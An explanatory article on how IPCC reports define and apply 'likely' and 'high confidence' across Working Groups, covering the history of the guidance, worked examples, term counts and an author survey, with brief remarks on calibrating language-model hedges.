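# Consistent confidence language across scientific fields: the IPCC's record and what it implies for AI models

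## What do "likely" and "high confidence" mean in an IPCC report?

In a scientific assessment, experts review a body of literature and judge how well established its findings are, usually for policymakers. They have to report how sure they are of each finding, and they mostly do so in words. But a physicist and an economist can both write "likely" and have quite different odds in mind. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, responded with official definitions, which its authors should apply in the same way to ice sheets, fisheries and carbon taxes. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also express doubt in words, on any subject a user raises, but mostly without official definitions.

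### How a finding reaches the summary

The IPCC was founded in 1988. Its 195 member governments decide which reports to commission, and scientists write them in three Working Groups. WGI assesses the physical science of climate change, WGII assesses its impacts and how people and ecosystems adapt, and WGIII assesses mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. A round of reports takes about seven years. The Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) came out between 2021 and 2023, and scientists are now drafting the Seventh (AR7).

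The scale of IPCC assessments makes it hard to use these terms consistently. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops on how the Panel works, AR7 has 664 authors and review editors, with 10 to 20 authors per chapter. In AR6, each Working Group's report was 2,000 to 3,000 pages long, and WGII's cited up to 32,000 references. Nobody can know all that material well enough to check whether "high confidence" in a chapter on glaciers has as much support as "high confidence" in a chapter on carbon prices.

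A chapter goes through several drafts, and its authors meet four times for a week each. *IPCC First Order Draft* (Davies, 2026) describes the early stages of a WGI chapter for AR7, on which Davies is a lead author. About twenty lead authors agreed on a rough outline in Paris in December 2025 and later split into small teams by section. For the draft, they weighed the strength of the evidence, the agreement among independent studies and what had changed since AR6. Outside experts could review the draft from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026) reports that the chapter drew more than 4,000 comments, which its authors worked through in Arusha, Tanzania, in November. Authors have to answer every comment, either by accepting it or by explaining why they did not.

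The chapter's key findings go into an executive summary at the front of the chapter. A smaller group, mostly the people who coordinate the chapters, then writes the Summary for Policymakers (SPM), the short front part of the whole report. Governments approve the SPM line by line. In the AR6 SPM from WGI, readers can trace a finding back to the chapters because the IPCC put the numbers of the supporting sections in curly brackets.

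When the approval session alters the SPM, authors may revise the chapters to match, a step known as "trickle-back". The IPCC (2021) listed such edits for WGI's AR6 report. One replacement text assigns "medium confidence" to the statement that global temperature last stayed 2.5°C or more above its 1850–1900 level over 3 million years ago. The authors make the final judgement of confidence themselves and choose the words for it from a short official list.

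### The three scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) drew up the list in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* after a meeting of all three Working Groups in California. They built on two earlier rounds of guidance and on an outside review of the IPCC from the same year. In the next assessment, AR6, Working Group I (IPCC) kept the same language and Working Group II (IPCC) used the same framework. The 2026 workshop briefing still cites the Note as the IPCC's guidance.

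The Note covers all three Working Groups, though each may add more specific guidance. Review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments, also help keep the terms consistent within one Working Group's report. Under the Note, nobody is responsible for keeping them consistent across the three reports.

Likelihood comes first, since it is the only one of the three scales with numbers. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities.

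| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms, which authors may use when appropriate.

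The ranges overlap. "Likely" means a probability of 66 to 100 percent, not 66 to 90 percent, so anything "very likely" or "virtually certain" is also "likely". An outcome with a probability of 97 percent is "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely".

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose whichever of the four terms conveys the most information, which here is "extremely likely". A reader who sees a plain "likely" therefore has some reason to suspect that the authors could not support 90 percent. The reader can't be sure, because the authors may have had good grounds for a lower bound of 66 percent and no grounds for any particular upper bound.

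The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so "likely" would not be wrong for a probability of 65 percent. Calling one outcome likely implies that all the alternatives are unlikely. Unlike the other terms, "about as likely as not" has both a floor and a ceiling in the middle of the scale. Authors may use it for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, but not to say that they don't know, as with a process that nobody understands.

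When authors can be more precise than a likelihood term allows, they should give a probability range or a full distribution. In WGI's AR6 report, two numbers in square brackets normally show the "very likely" range, or 90 percent interval, according to a footnote in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*.

Unlike likelihood, confidence has no numerical scale. Its five levels (very low, low, medium, high and very high) express a judgement about whether a finding is valid. The guidance for the previous report had calibrated confidence numerically, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), but the 2010 Note explicitly says that confidence should not be read as a probability. "High confidence" therefore does not mean 80 percent or any other percentage. It is also different from statistical confidence, as in a 95 percent confidence interval.

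Under IPCC guidance, authors should use the bottom two confidence levels only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting such findings. A chapter may therefore have few "low confidence" findings because its authors left the weak ones out, rather than because its subject is well understood.

Authors base their confidence in a finding on two simpler ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence can be measurements, theory, model results, an understanding of the mechanism or expert judgement, and authors consider its type, amount, quality and consistency. It is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. Agreement means agreement across the scientific community, not only among the chapter's authors. The two ratings can differ. For example, a dozen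 small studies may all find the same thing without convincing most specialists.

Authors rate evidence and agreement on three levels each, which gives nine combinations. Paragraph 8 of the Note contains rules for what authors may report in six of them.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible; otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or probability if possible; otherwise the two ratings | Confidence level or probability |
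| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible; otherwise the two ratings |
| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible; otherwise the two ratings |

In the cells without a rule, authors have to decide for themselves whether they can support a confidence level. Even in the other cells, no formula determines the level. Confidence should rise towards the top right corner, but Mastrandrea and colleagues allow different levels for the same combination of evidence and agreement, so two teams can agree completely about the evidence, choose the same cell, and still report different confidence levels.

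### Rules for choosing a term

Paragraph 11 of the Note sorts findings into six cases by how much the authors know about a variable. A variable can be anything they measure, simulate or derive, such as sea level or the price of wheat.

| Case | What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The variable is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement ratings, with no confidence level |
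| B | The direction of change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement; also how far they rule out the opposite change |
| C | An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement; also the assumptions |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | A probability for an event or a set of outcomes | A likelihood term |
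| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution as a graph, or percentiles from it |

The cases explain much of the difference in vocabulary between fields. A climate modeller with a large set of simulations often starts at case E. Someone who studies how city governments adapt to floods may never get beyond case B, however good the research is. Even if both follow the Note exactly, only the modeller's findings will have probabilities attached.

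For each key finding, authors need to provide a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the underlying evidence and agreement and how the authors evaluated them. It may cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence, and which assumptions the result depends on. Findings with a likelihood term need this account too. Even when a good probability calculation supports a "very likely", the authors still need to explain why the inputs can be trusted.

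In cases E and F, confidence in the finding should already be "high" or "very high", so authors may leave the confidence level unstated. A "very likely" with no stated confidence level therefore means that the probability is at least 90 percent and that the evidence behind that probability is strong.

When confidence is lower, readers need to see it. WGI's AR6 authors (IPCC) did this in their estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper end. The probability attaches to the range as a whole, while the confidence levels show that the authors trusted their evidence against very low values more than their evidence against very high ones. (Scholars still dispute how the two scales relate to each other.)

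When evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors can state a finding as fact, without a likelihood or confidence term.

### One invented finding, worked twice

In an imaginary mountain region, melting snow causes a flood each spring. A WGII team wants to report how 2°C of warming there would affect the flood's date.

The team has records from twelve river gauges, a sound physical argument (warmer springs melt snow sooner) and two computer models. Both models bring the flood forward, one by 3 days and the other by 25. Practically every specialist accepts the direction. The team rates the evidence as medium and agreement as high, which permits a confidence level if the authors feel able to give one. Since they know the direction and not the size, they are in case B, and a likelihood term is not on the menu. They write:

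*If the region warms by 2°C, snowmelt floods will come earlier (medium confidence).*

The chapter then has to explain why the authors do not expect a later flood. Heavier winter snowfall could delay the melt at high altitude, for example, but only one of the twelve gauges shows any sign of this. A second team could look at the same evidence and write "high confidence", and the Note would not rule out either team's rating.

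The finding is also conditional on the region warming by 2°C. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to evaluate separately whether that warming will happen, which is mostly a question for WGI. A team can therefore be quite sure about the flood at 2°C even when nobody is sure the region will warm that much.

For the next report, a new team has sixty gauges and forty simulations from eight models. In 36 of the 40 simulations, the flood comes between 5 and 20 days earlier. In three it shifts by less than 5 days, and in one by more than 20. The evidence is now robust and agreement is high, and the team can assign a probability to the range of 5 to 20 days.

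It is tempting to divide 36 by 40, get 90 percent, and write "very likely". But the eight models are not eight independent witnesses. They share assumptions about how snow melts, and if those are wrong then all forty simulations are wrong together. The Note warns that experts tend to underestimate exactly this kind of uncertainty. It also warns that groups drift towards a common view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Suppose that the team does this, and that nobody will vouch for 90 percent but everyone is happy with two in three. Then they write:

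*If the region warms by 2°C, snowmelt floods will likely come 5 to 20 days earlier.*

Confidence is high, so they need not mention it.

"Medium confidence" describes the state of the evidence and "likely" describes a probability, so the two terms are not points on a single scale. The two teams also made different claims, the earlier one about the direction of the change and the later one about the number of days. The flood came earlier in all forty simulations, so the later team could have used a considerably stronger term than "likely" for the direction alone. It used a weaker term because its claim was more precise.

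The IPCC's AR6 Working Group I report describes a trade-off between reliability and informativeness. A wide range can be "very likely" and still tell a planner little, while a narrow one tells the planner more, but new evidence is more likely to contradict it. This trade-off also complicates comparisons between fields. If hydrologists mostly give numbers of days and political scientists mostly give only the direction of a change, counting how often each field writes "likely" will partly measure how precise each tries to be.

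### Calibration and three kinds of consistency

One spring cannot show whether the second team was right to write "likely". If the region warms by 2°C and the flood comes 30 days early, that would not prove the team wrong, because "likely" leaves up to a third of the probability for outcomes outside the range. Checking the team's use of the term requires many statements that use it. Such a check measures calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove right.

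Suppose physics, ecology and economics each produced 100 forecasts labelled "likely", and the outcomes of all 300 are now known. In physics 85 proved right, in ecology 70 and in economics 55. The total is 210 out of 300, or 70 percent, which is within the range for "likely", yet the economics forecasts were little better than a coin toss. Calibration has to be checked field by field because, as here, good results in one field can make up for poor results in another.

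Even this simple example has two problems. First, small samples can mislead. If each of ten independent "likely" forecasts has an 80 percent chance of being right, six or fewer will be right about one time in eight by chance alone. Second, we cannot use a range that runs to 100 percent to detect excessive caution. If the physicists had been right 100 times out of 100, their results would still have fit "likely", even though the word badly understated what they knew.

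A hedge is a word or phrase that signals how sure a speaker or a model is, such as "probably", "I believe" or "almost certainly". Technical papers on language models call it an "epistemic marker". The IPCC's terms are hedges with published definitions, but most other hedges, usually including a model's "probably", have no official range to check against. Researchers can still compare how often a model's "probably" answers are correct in different fields, such as medicine and history, without knowing what the rate should be in either.

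"Consistent" can mean three separate things here:

- **Consistent assignment:** equal evidence receives the same term in every field.
- **Consistent accuracy:** statements carrying the same probability term prove right at rates within its stated range in every field.
- **Consistent reading:** readers take the same meaning from a term in every field.

One kind of consistency can exist without the others. Suppose that ecologists and economists both write "likely" whenever six good studies out of eight agree. Assignment seems consistent, but if economies change faster than forests do, the economists' forecasts will fail more often, and accuracy will not be consistent. The economists could fix this by requiring seven studies out of eight, but then the two fields would use different words for the same amount of evidence. Achieving both kinds of consistency requires a definition of "equal evidence"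 that includes how much studies of each kind deserve trust, which is much harder to agree on than a count of studies.

Readers can misinterpret these terms even when authors use them correctly, and IPCC authors can misinterpret them too. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines and found that their interpretations of the terms only partly matched the Guidance Note.

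Of the two main scales, only likelihood can be scored directly for accuracy, because only likelihood has numbers. Scoring is still slow, because many IPCC findings concern the end of the century and conditional findings can be checked only if their conditions are met. In the flood example, nobody can score the forecast until the region has warmed by 2°C.

The Note doesn't give confidence levels an expected success rate, so if 60 out of 100 "medium confidence" findings prove right, researchers can't use it to judge whether that is good or bad. They can run weaker tests, such as checking whether "high confidence" findings hold up more often than "medium confidence" ones, or whether "high confidence" findings hold up about equally often in different fields. A large gap between fields would be worth knowing about, though it would not contradict the Note's definitions.

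The more natural test of a confidence level is whether an outsider who used the traceable account to rate the evidence and agreement afresh would assign the same level. This only works if the account is detailed enough to follow, and Miersch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that it often isn't. They say the framework is hard to apply and that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process others could repeat. For evidence on how well climate policies have worked, they recommend basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by explicit rules that a second team could check.

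## Did the IPCC's authors use the terms in the same way across fields?

The IPCC published two full assessments before it gave its authors any common rules for describing uncertainty, and by then the Working Groups had begun to describe it differently. Guidance followed in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Usage became more similar, mainly because authors in every field moved towards the confidence scale. It is much less clear whether "high confidence" represents equally strong evidence in every field. Researchers who have studied the question mostly counted words or surveyed authors rather than rating the evidence themselves.

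### The first three assessments

In the First Assessment Report (1990), only WGI graded its findings by certainty. Its summary grouped them under headings that stated how certain they were, and a few chapters gave levels of confidence without numbers. In the Second Assessment, five years later, WGI's authors discussed the need for a consistent framework but did not adopt one, while most of WGII's chapters rated their main findings by confidence. Mastrandrea and Mach, who both helped write the 2010 Guidance Note, describe this early history in *Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports* (2011).

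Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. They defined each level of confidence as a range of probabilities. "Very high confidence" meant at least 95 percent, "medium confidence" meant 33 to 67 percent, and "very low confidence" meant 5 percent or less. Four other terms, from "speculative" to "well established", described evidence and agreement together. Authors also had to write a traceable account of their judgements. Moss and Schneider did not expect their guidance to be final, and wrote that "guidelines such as these will never truly be completed."

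WGII followed the new guidance closely. WGI departed from it and devised the likelihood scale to describe uncertainties it had judged mostly from statistics. WGIII used no official terms at all. The Synthesis Report, which combines the three groups' findings, had to describe the certainty of each finding in the way its original authors had chosen.

### The Fourth Assessment

The next guidance, from the IPCC (2005), made both scales official and tried to distinguish them. Likelihood described the chance of a well-defined outcome, while confidence described the chance that a model, an analysis or a statement was correct. Both scales defined their terms with numbers. For example, "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, "medium" about 5 and "low" about 2.

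But some of the terms had been redefined since 2000. "Very high confidence" now meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, while Moss and Schneider had set the minimum at 95 percent. A WGII finding could therefore keep the same rating from 2001 to 2007 even though the maximum allowed chance that it was wrong had doubled from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10.

According to the guidance, the three groups also worked with different material: natural science in WGI, social science in WGIII and both in WGII. Each group went on to favour a different scale. The table shows which official language each group used in the first four assessments, as Mastrandrea and Mach record it.

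| Assessment | WGI (physical science) | WGII (impacts and adaptation) | WGIII (mitigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | Headings by degree of certainty; some confidence levels without numbers | None | None |
| Second, 1995 | None in common use | Confidence levels without numbers | None |
| Third, 2001 | Mainly its own likelihood scale | Mainly confidence levels with numbers | None |
| Fourth, 2007 | Mainly likelihood terms | Mainly confidence levels with numbers | Evidence and agreement terms only |

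WGIII explained in its Summary for Policymakers that it could not use the two numerical scales because the disciplines it assessed study human choices. For example, it wrote that emissions would keep growing over the next few decades under current policies, and rated this "high agreement, much evidence". WGI would probably have tried to assign a probability to this finding, and WGII would have given it a confidence level, which at that time also implied a probability.

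Some of these differences are reasonable. Mastrandrea and Mach thought that WGI's and WGII's preferences suited the kinds of evidence behind their projections. The differences are more worrying where the groups had similar questions and similar kinds of evidence but still used the terms differently.

The clearest such case concerns the causes of past changes. WGI's authors had to judge how much of the observed warming was due to human activity, and WGII's authors had to judge how far that warming had affected glaciers, plants and animals. The two groups defined attribution to a cause in compatible ways. In their chapter, WGI's authors chose a likelihood term based on statistical studies, then lowered it to allow for uncertainties the studies had left out, without saying by how much. WGII's chapter also used likelihood terms but mentioned no such reduction. A "likely" in the WGI chapter could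 therefore have been lowered from "very likely", while a "likely" in the WGII chapter may have been the studies' unadjusted result.

This is about the closest the record comes to showing that authors assigned the terms inconsistently. But the evidence is limited to what the chapters mention, and WGII's authors may have made a similar allowance without writing it down.

Individual reports also mixed the two scales. WGII's SPM called it "likely" that human-caused warming had discernibly influenced many physical and biological systems, then expressed "high confidence" in nearly the same claim. It assigned "very high confidence" to its finding about growing risks to coasts, which the longer technical summary also called "very likely". One WGI chapter included a table with a so-called confidence scale that combined terms from both official scales. Mastrandrea and Mach identified at least four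 different ways WGI and WGII had used the two scales. The Synthesis Report sometimes had to omit the uncertainty terms when it combined findings from different groups.

### The InterAcademy Council's review

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in *Climate change assessments* (2010) after errors were found in the Fourth Assessment. The best-known error was in WGII's report, which put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 at "very high". That phrase applies a confidence level to a likelihood, so it belongs to neither scale. Twelve expert comments on the second draft addressed the section, and two raised real doubts about the claim, but the authors left the text unchanged.

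The Council treated the glacier claim as a failure of review and covered uncertainty in a separate chapter, where it criticized WGII most. One section of WGII's SPM contained 71 conclusions about future impacts, many of which specified neither a date nor a climate scenario. For example, the SPM expressed "high confidence" that health risks from heatwaves in Central and Eastern Europe would increase and that forests there would become less productive, but it didn't specify by when or after how much warming. The Council remarked that a statement this vague probably does have an 80 percent chance of being true under some set of circumstances. Readers therefore learn little from the 80 percent figure.

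Other findings had too little evidence to support them. WGII's SPM assigned "high confidence" to a passage on African farming that included the claim that yields from rain-fed crops in some countries could fall "by up to 50% by 2020". The passage was based on a few unpublished studies. Under the IPCC's 2005 guidance, the confidence scale was meant mainly for findings with high agreement and much evidence, so a different scale would have suited this passage better. The Council added in a footnote that the words "up to" arguably made the claim certain to be true.

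WGI did better, largely because it supported its terms with intervals and probability distributions. But its authors added three likelihood terms to those in the 2005 guidance, and some of the resulting ranges overlapped awkwardly. A 55 percent probability was both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". The Council also doubted that WGI needed two scales. For example, rolling two sixes with fair dice is extremely unlikely, and saying that one is very confident of this adds nothing.

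WGIII had refused to use numbers, and the Council mostly agreed with that decision. Of the 26 main conclusions in WGIII's SPM, 22 were qualitative, so likelihood terms would not have suited them. The other four were estimates from sets of models with different assumptions. The spread between such models shows how much the assumptions matter and should not be read as the margin of error of a single correct model. The Council also recommended that all three groups adopt WGIII's ratings of evidence and agreement in their SPMs, with probabilities as an optional addition.

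### What the 2010 Note changed

The Council released its review on 30 August 2010. The three Working Groups had already met in July to plan new guidance, so some of the changes would probably have happened anyway. In an annex to the Guidance Note, the IPCC responds to each of the Council's six recommendations on uncertainty.

| The Council's recommendation | What the 2010 Guidance Note did |
|---|---|
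| Every group should rate evidence and agreement in its SPM, and add probabilities where appropriate | Told authors to base every key finding on these ratings, but let them publish a confidence level instead |
| Chapter authors should give a traceable account of their ratings | Required one for every key finding |
| Give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and state the basis | Tied probabilities mainly to findings with high or very high confidence |
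| Do not use the confidence scale to give probabilities to ill-defined outcomes | Removed the numbers from the confidence scale |
| Express likelihood in numbers as well as words | Defined the ranges more explicitly and encouraged authors to give more precise figures |
| Use formal methods for collecting expert judgements where practical | Encouraged them where appropriate |

The first response fell well short of the Council's recommendation that policymakers see the ratings of evidence and agreement. Under the Note, authors could rate both in the chapter and show policymakers only the result.

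The third response was ambiguous almost from the start. According to the annex, authors should assign a probability only when their confidence is "high" or "very high". A year later, *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011) allowed probabilities at lower confidence levels too, as long as authors stated the level. The Working Group co-chairs contributed to both documents.

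Removing the numbers from the confidence scale had the largest consequences. A vague finding no longer came with an implied 80 percent chance of being correct, but it could still be rated "high confidence" and was just as vague. The change also removed the benchmark for checking confidence levels against events. In principle, someone could have collected WGII's "high confidence" findings from 2007 and checked whether about 8 in 10 came true, but many were worded too loosely to score. Even now that 2020 has passed, the African crop claim is no easier to judge than it was in 2007, because any loss from zero to one half would fit it.

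Once the confidence scale had no numbers, however, fields that had avoided it could use it. The Note's authors expected it to suit findings about adaptation and, in WGIII, about human choices. They did not expect every field to use the same mix of terms, and they predicted that WGIII would have little basis for likelihood terms, even if the guidance permitted them.

### Counts of the terms since 2007

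Mach and colleagues (2017) made the main comparison of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. They counted the official terms in the Summaries for Policymakers and the chapters' executive summaries, and sorted the confidence levels and the ratings of evidence and agreement into low, medium and high certainty. The IPCC later adapted one of their diagrams to explain its approach in the Sixth Assessment.

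The three groups used the terms more similarly in the Fifth Assessment, which was the first to use the 2010 Note. Confidence levels made up a larger share of each group's terms than before, including in WGIII, whose authors had used none in 2007. Authors also attached official terms to more of their findings.

The old differences persisted, though. WGI still used likelihood terms more than the other two groups did, and the groups differed considerably in how they used evidence and agreement terms in the SPMs. Some chapters also continued to print "robust evidence, high agreement", although under the guidance they should have gone on to give a confidence level or a probability. Two chapters could therefore publish the same judgement in different words, and readers could not easily tell that it was the same. Mach's team attributed this to fairly arbitrary preferences among Working Groups and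 disciplines.

*Medium confusion*, a commentary from the international sustainability research network Future Earth, describes the same pattern. It welcomes the shared definitions but observes that likelihood terms do not appear very often in WGII's report.

A shared vocabulary makes it easier to check whether authors apply terms consistently, but word counts can't show whether authors in two fields used the same term for equally strong evidence. If WGII wrote "high confidence" twice as often as WGIII, it might have had better evidence, applied lower standards, or left out more of its weak findings.

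Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) drew a bolder conclusion from a similar count, which covered the official terms in WGI's part of the Fifth Assessment. The average confidence level was "medium". The average likelihood was "likely" (66 to 100 percent), or "unlikely" (0 to 33 percent) for outcomes that the IPCC's authors considered improbable. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues called this tone remarkably conservative and blamed the IPCC's own recommendations, the complexity of climate research and the political pressure on climate scientists.

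The count may well be right, but it doesn't show that WGI's authors were too cautious. A report on the physics of the climate covers many open questions, and "medium confidence" is the correct rating for a lot of them. To establish excessive caution, one would have to check how often the authors' statements proved correct. The count also covers only one Working Group, so it cannot show whether physical scientists are more or less cautious than ecologists or economists.

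Two later studies looked at change over time. Janzwood (2020) covered three special reports, and Molina and Abadal (2021) followed the ratings in SPMs over thirty years. Kause and colleagues cite both as evidence that high confidence levels have become more common since 1990. Progress in climate science may not explain the whole increase, because authors have also become more selective about what they put in a summary. The special reports show how large the effect of this selection can be.

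The special reports are also useful because authors from all three Working Groups wrote each one together. They covered 1.5°C of warming (2018), land (2019), and the ocean and frozen regions (2019). The count included the full chapters as well as the summaries, unlike the comparison of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments.

Official terms had become far more frequent, rising from an average of 4.3 per page in the SPMs of the Fourth Assessment to 11.0 in the land report's SPM and 10.8 in the ocean report's. Most of these terms now came from the confidence scale, which accounted for 79.4 percent of the terms in one of the three SPMs, 93.6 percent in another and 98.5 percent in the third.

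The percentages for confidence terms are published in the order 1.5°C, land, ocean, but that order looks wrong. In the 1.5°C report's Summary for Policymakers (SPM), likelihood terms made up 6.4 percent and evidence and agreement terms did not occur, which leaves exactly 93.6 percent for confidence terms. In the land report's SPM, evidence and agreement terms made up 1.5 percent, which leaves 98.5 percent if there were no likelihood terms. The 79.4 percent would then belong to the ocean report. Whatever the correct order, confidence terms were by far the most common type in all three summaries.

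Evidence and agreement terms had almost vanished from the summaries. They were absent from one and made up 1.5 and 0.5 percent of the terms in the other two. The InterAcademy Council had wanted every SPM to use this scale. It was still common in the chapters, so the authors were still rating evidence and agreement but rarely passing the ratings on to policymakers.

Low-certainty ratings were similarly fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the SPM. Someone who read only the summaries would think the authors were sure of almost everything, when they had left out most of what they were unsure about. Any study that relies on SPMs to track confidence over three decades therefore cannot tell whether confidence rose because the evidence improved or because the selection became stricter.

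Authors also often merged findings when writing the executive summary. Two related claims, each with its own rating in the chapter, would become one broader claim with a single new rating. The new rating is harder for an outsider to check because it has no exact counterpart in the chapter.

Differences between the Working Groups persisted when their authors wrote a report together. In the 1.5°C report, chapter 3 had 42 percent of the WGI authors but 71 percent of all likelihood terms. Training may explain part of this, since physical scientists tend to favor probabilities wherever they work. But if training were the only cause, the chapter's share of the terms should be closer to 42 percent. Its subject must also have played a part, since the chapter assesses the physical changes and impacts to expect at 1.5°C, and much of that evidence comes from models. This count can't be used to separate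 the two explanations, because the physical scientists were in that chapter because of its subject.

Some uses of the terms were slips. One chapter of the land report stated that large shifts in land use and crop choice "will likely be necessary" to sustain growth in production. The word "likely" was not in italics, which normally mark an official term, and it does not seem to be based on a probability estimate. Because "likely" is a common word, authors can use it out of habit and appear to claim a probability of at least 66 percent.

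### A survey of the authors

In 2018, Kause and colleagues invited IPCC authors working on the land report, other special reports and AR6 to take a survey, and 346 opened it. Many skipped questions, and almost half did not give their discipline. The researchers first asked respondents how familiar they were with the IPCC's guidance on confidence and how often they followed it.

| Field | Answers | Familiar or very familiar with the guidance | Follow it always or very frequently |
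|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 16 | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 45 | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 29 | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 49–52 | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 26–28 | 64% | 50% |

Physical scientists knew the guidance best and followed it most, which fits the counts. Respondents from every discipline rated its clarity and usefulness about the same, so the difference was not because other fields found it confusing or useless. The 81 percent in the top row is only 13 of 16 people, with a standard 95 percent interval of roughly 57 to 93 percent. The general pattern is believable, but the exact gap between physical scientists and engineers is unreliable. The authors were also reporting their own habits, and someone who always follows the guidance may still follow it wrongly.

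The next part of the survey came closer to testing whether respondents assigned confidence levels consistently. They saw seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement, such as "medium evidence, high agreement", and could choose a confidence level for each or decline to give one. They generally followed the Note, choosing higher confidence as either rating rose. Evidence affected their choices somewhat more than agreement did.

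Experts from different fields arrived at much the same confidence level when they started from the same evidence and agreement ratings. For each step up in evidence, life scientists raised their confidence by 0.13 more than earth scientists did on the five-level scale, and engineers by 0.14 more. The margin of error for the life scientists' difference included zero.

This result is encouraging only for the last step of the process. In a real chapter, authors first have to decide whether twenty interview studies, or four economic models, amount to "medium" or "robust" evidence, whereas the survey supplied that rating. Most disagreement between fields would probably arise in that earlier step.

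Respondents across fields also departed from the Note. Under the Note, when agreement is low and evidence is limited, authors should report those two ratings and give no confidence level. Only 12 percent of respondents declined to give a level for that combination, and the rest chose one. The share who declined did not differ clearly between disciplines.

The last part of the survey tested whether the authors themselves read the terms consistently. Kause and colleagues showed them "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with "high confidence" or "medium confidence", and asked for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase suggested. An answer counted as correct only if both numbers fell inside the official range, so for "likely", 70 to 85 percent was correct but 60 to 80 percent was not.

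| Term and official range | With "high confidence" | With "medium confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (66–100%) | 50% correct | 18% correct |
| Very unlikely (0–10%) | 42% correct | 20% correct |

Even in the best case, half of the answers from IPCC authors did not fit the IPCC's definition. The drop from the left column to the right is more revealing, because under the Note "likely" means 66 to 100 percent whatever confidence level accompanies it. When respondents saw "medium confidence", however, they widened their ranges and moved them towards 50 percent. They seem to have adjusted the probability for the confidence level, much as WGI's authors had lowered their likelihood terms in 2007 to allow for what the studies left out.

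Strict scoring may explain part of the poor result. The official ranges are supposed to have fuzzy boundaries, so an answer of 65 to 90 percent for "likely" is hardly a misunderstanding. Strict scoring is a weaker explanation for "very unlikely", where the average answer spanned 16 percentage points and could not have fitted within the official range, which spans only 10.

Context made a small difference to the ranges, which averaged 21.4 points when the terms stood alone and 19.4 points when they were part of a sentence from an IPCC report. (These figures are from the paper's results. Its abstract gives the opposite direction.) Earth scientists gave correct ranges more often than social scientists did. Respondents who identified with several disciplines did better than those who identified with only one. In the single-discipline group, 29 percent got none of the eight questions right and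 5 percent got all of them.

None of these studies tested consistent accuracy. They counted terms or surveyed how people interpreted them, but didn't check how many past "likely" statements had come true in each field. They therefore don't show whether a "likely" from WGII has been as reliable as a "likely" from WGI. WGII and WGIII have also used likelihood terms so rarely that a fair comparison might have to pool several reports.

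### The Sixth and Seventh Assessments

The IPCC revised its guidance before both the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, but kept the 2010 Note unchanged for the Sixth so that the Fifth and Sixth would be comparable. This was sensible, but it also kept the ambiguities of the Fifth. The counts described above do not cover the Sixth Assessment's three main reports, so they cannot show whether authors became more consistent when the same guidance was used a second time.

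For AR7, there is no sign of a published replacement for the Note. The IPCC's 2026 briefing still refers to it, although authors may have received extra instructions that are not public. Any revision would now reach WGI's authors partway through their work, because they already have a first draft, which the IPCC opened to outside experts in August 2026.

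## Why did shared definitions not give shared meanings?

The Guidance Note explains what each of the three scales is for but gives much less detail on how they fit together, and IPCC authors have filled that gap in different ways. They also have little time for careful wording. A clearer Note might help with the gap, but it would do little for authors who add the confidence levels just before a deadline.

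### Two readings of "very likely"

The 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions found that, between 1979 and 2018, Arctic sea ice extent "very likely" decreased for every month of the year. "Very likely" means at least 90 percent probable, but it is unclear exactly what that probability applies to here.

On one reading, "very likely" means that the authors are at least 90 percent sure the ice shrank in every month. It then means much the same as "very high confidence", and authors choose the likelihood scale only because their evidence is numerical. On the other reading, "very likely" means that a particular statistical analysis gave a probability of at least 90 percent, and the authors use the confidence level to show how far they trust that analysis. Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, called the first reading "substitutional" and the second "non-substitutional",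 and thought that IPCC authors mostly followed the second. Plainer names are the interchangeable reading and the two-step reading.

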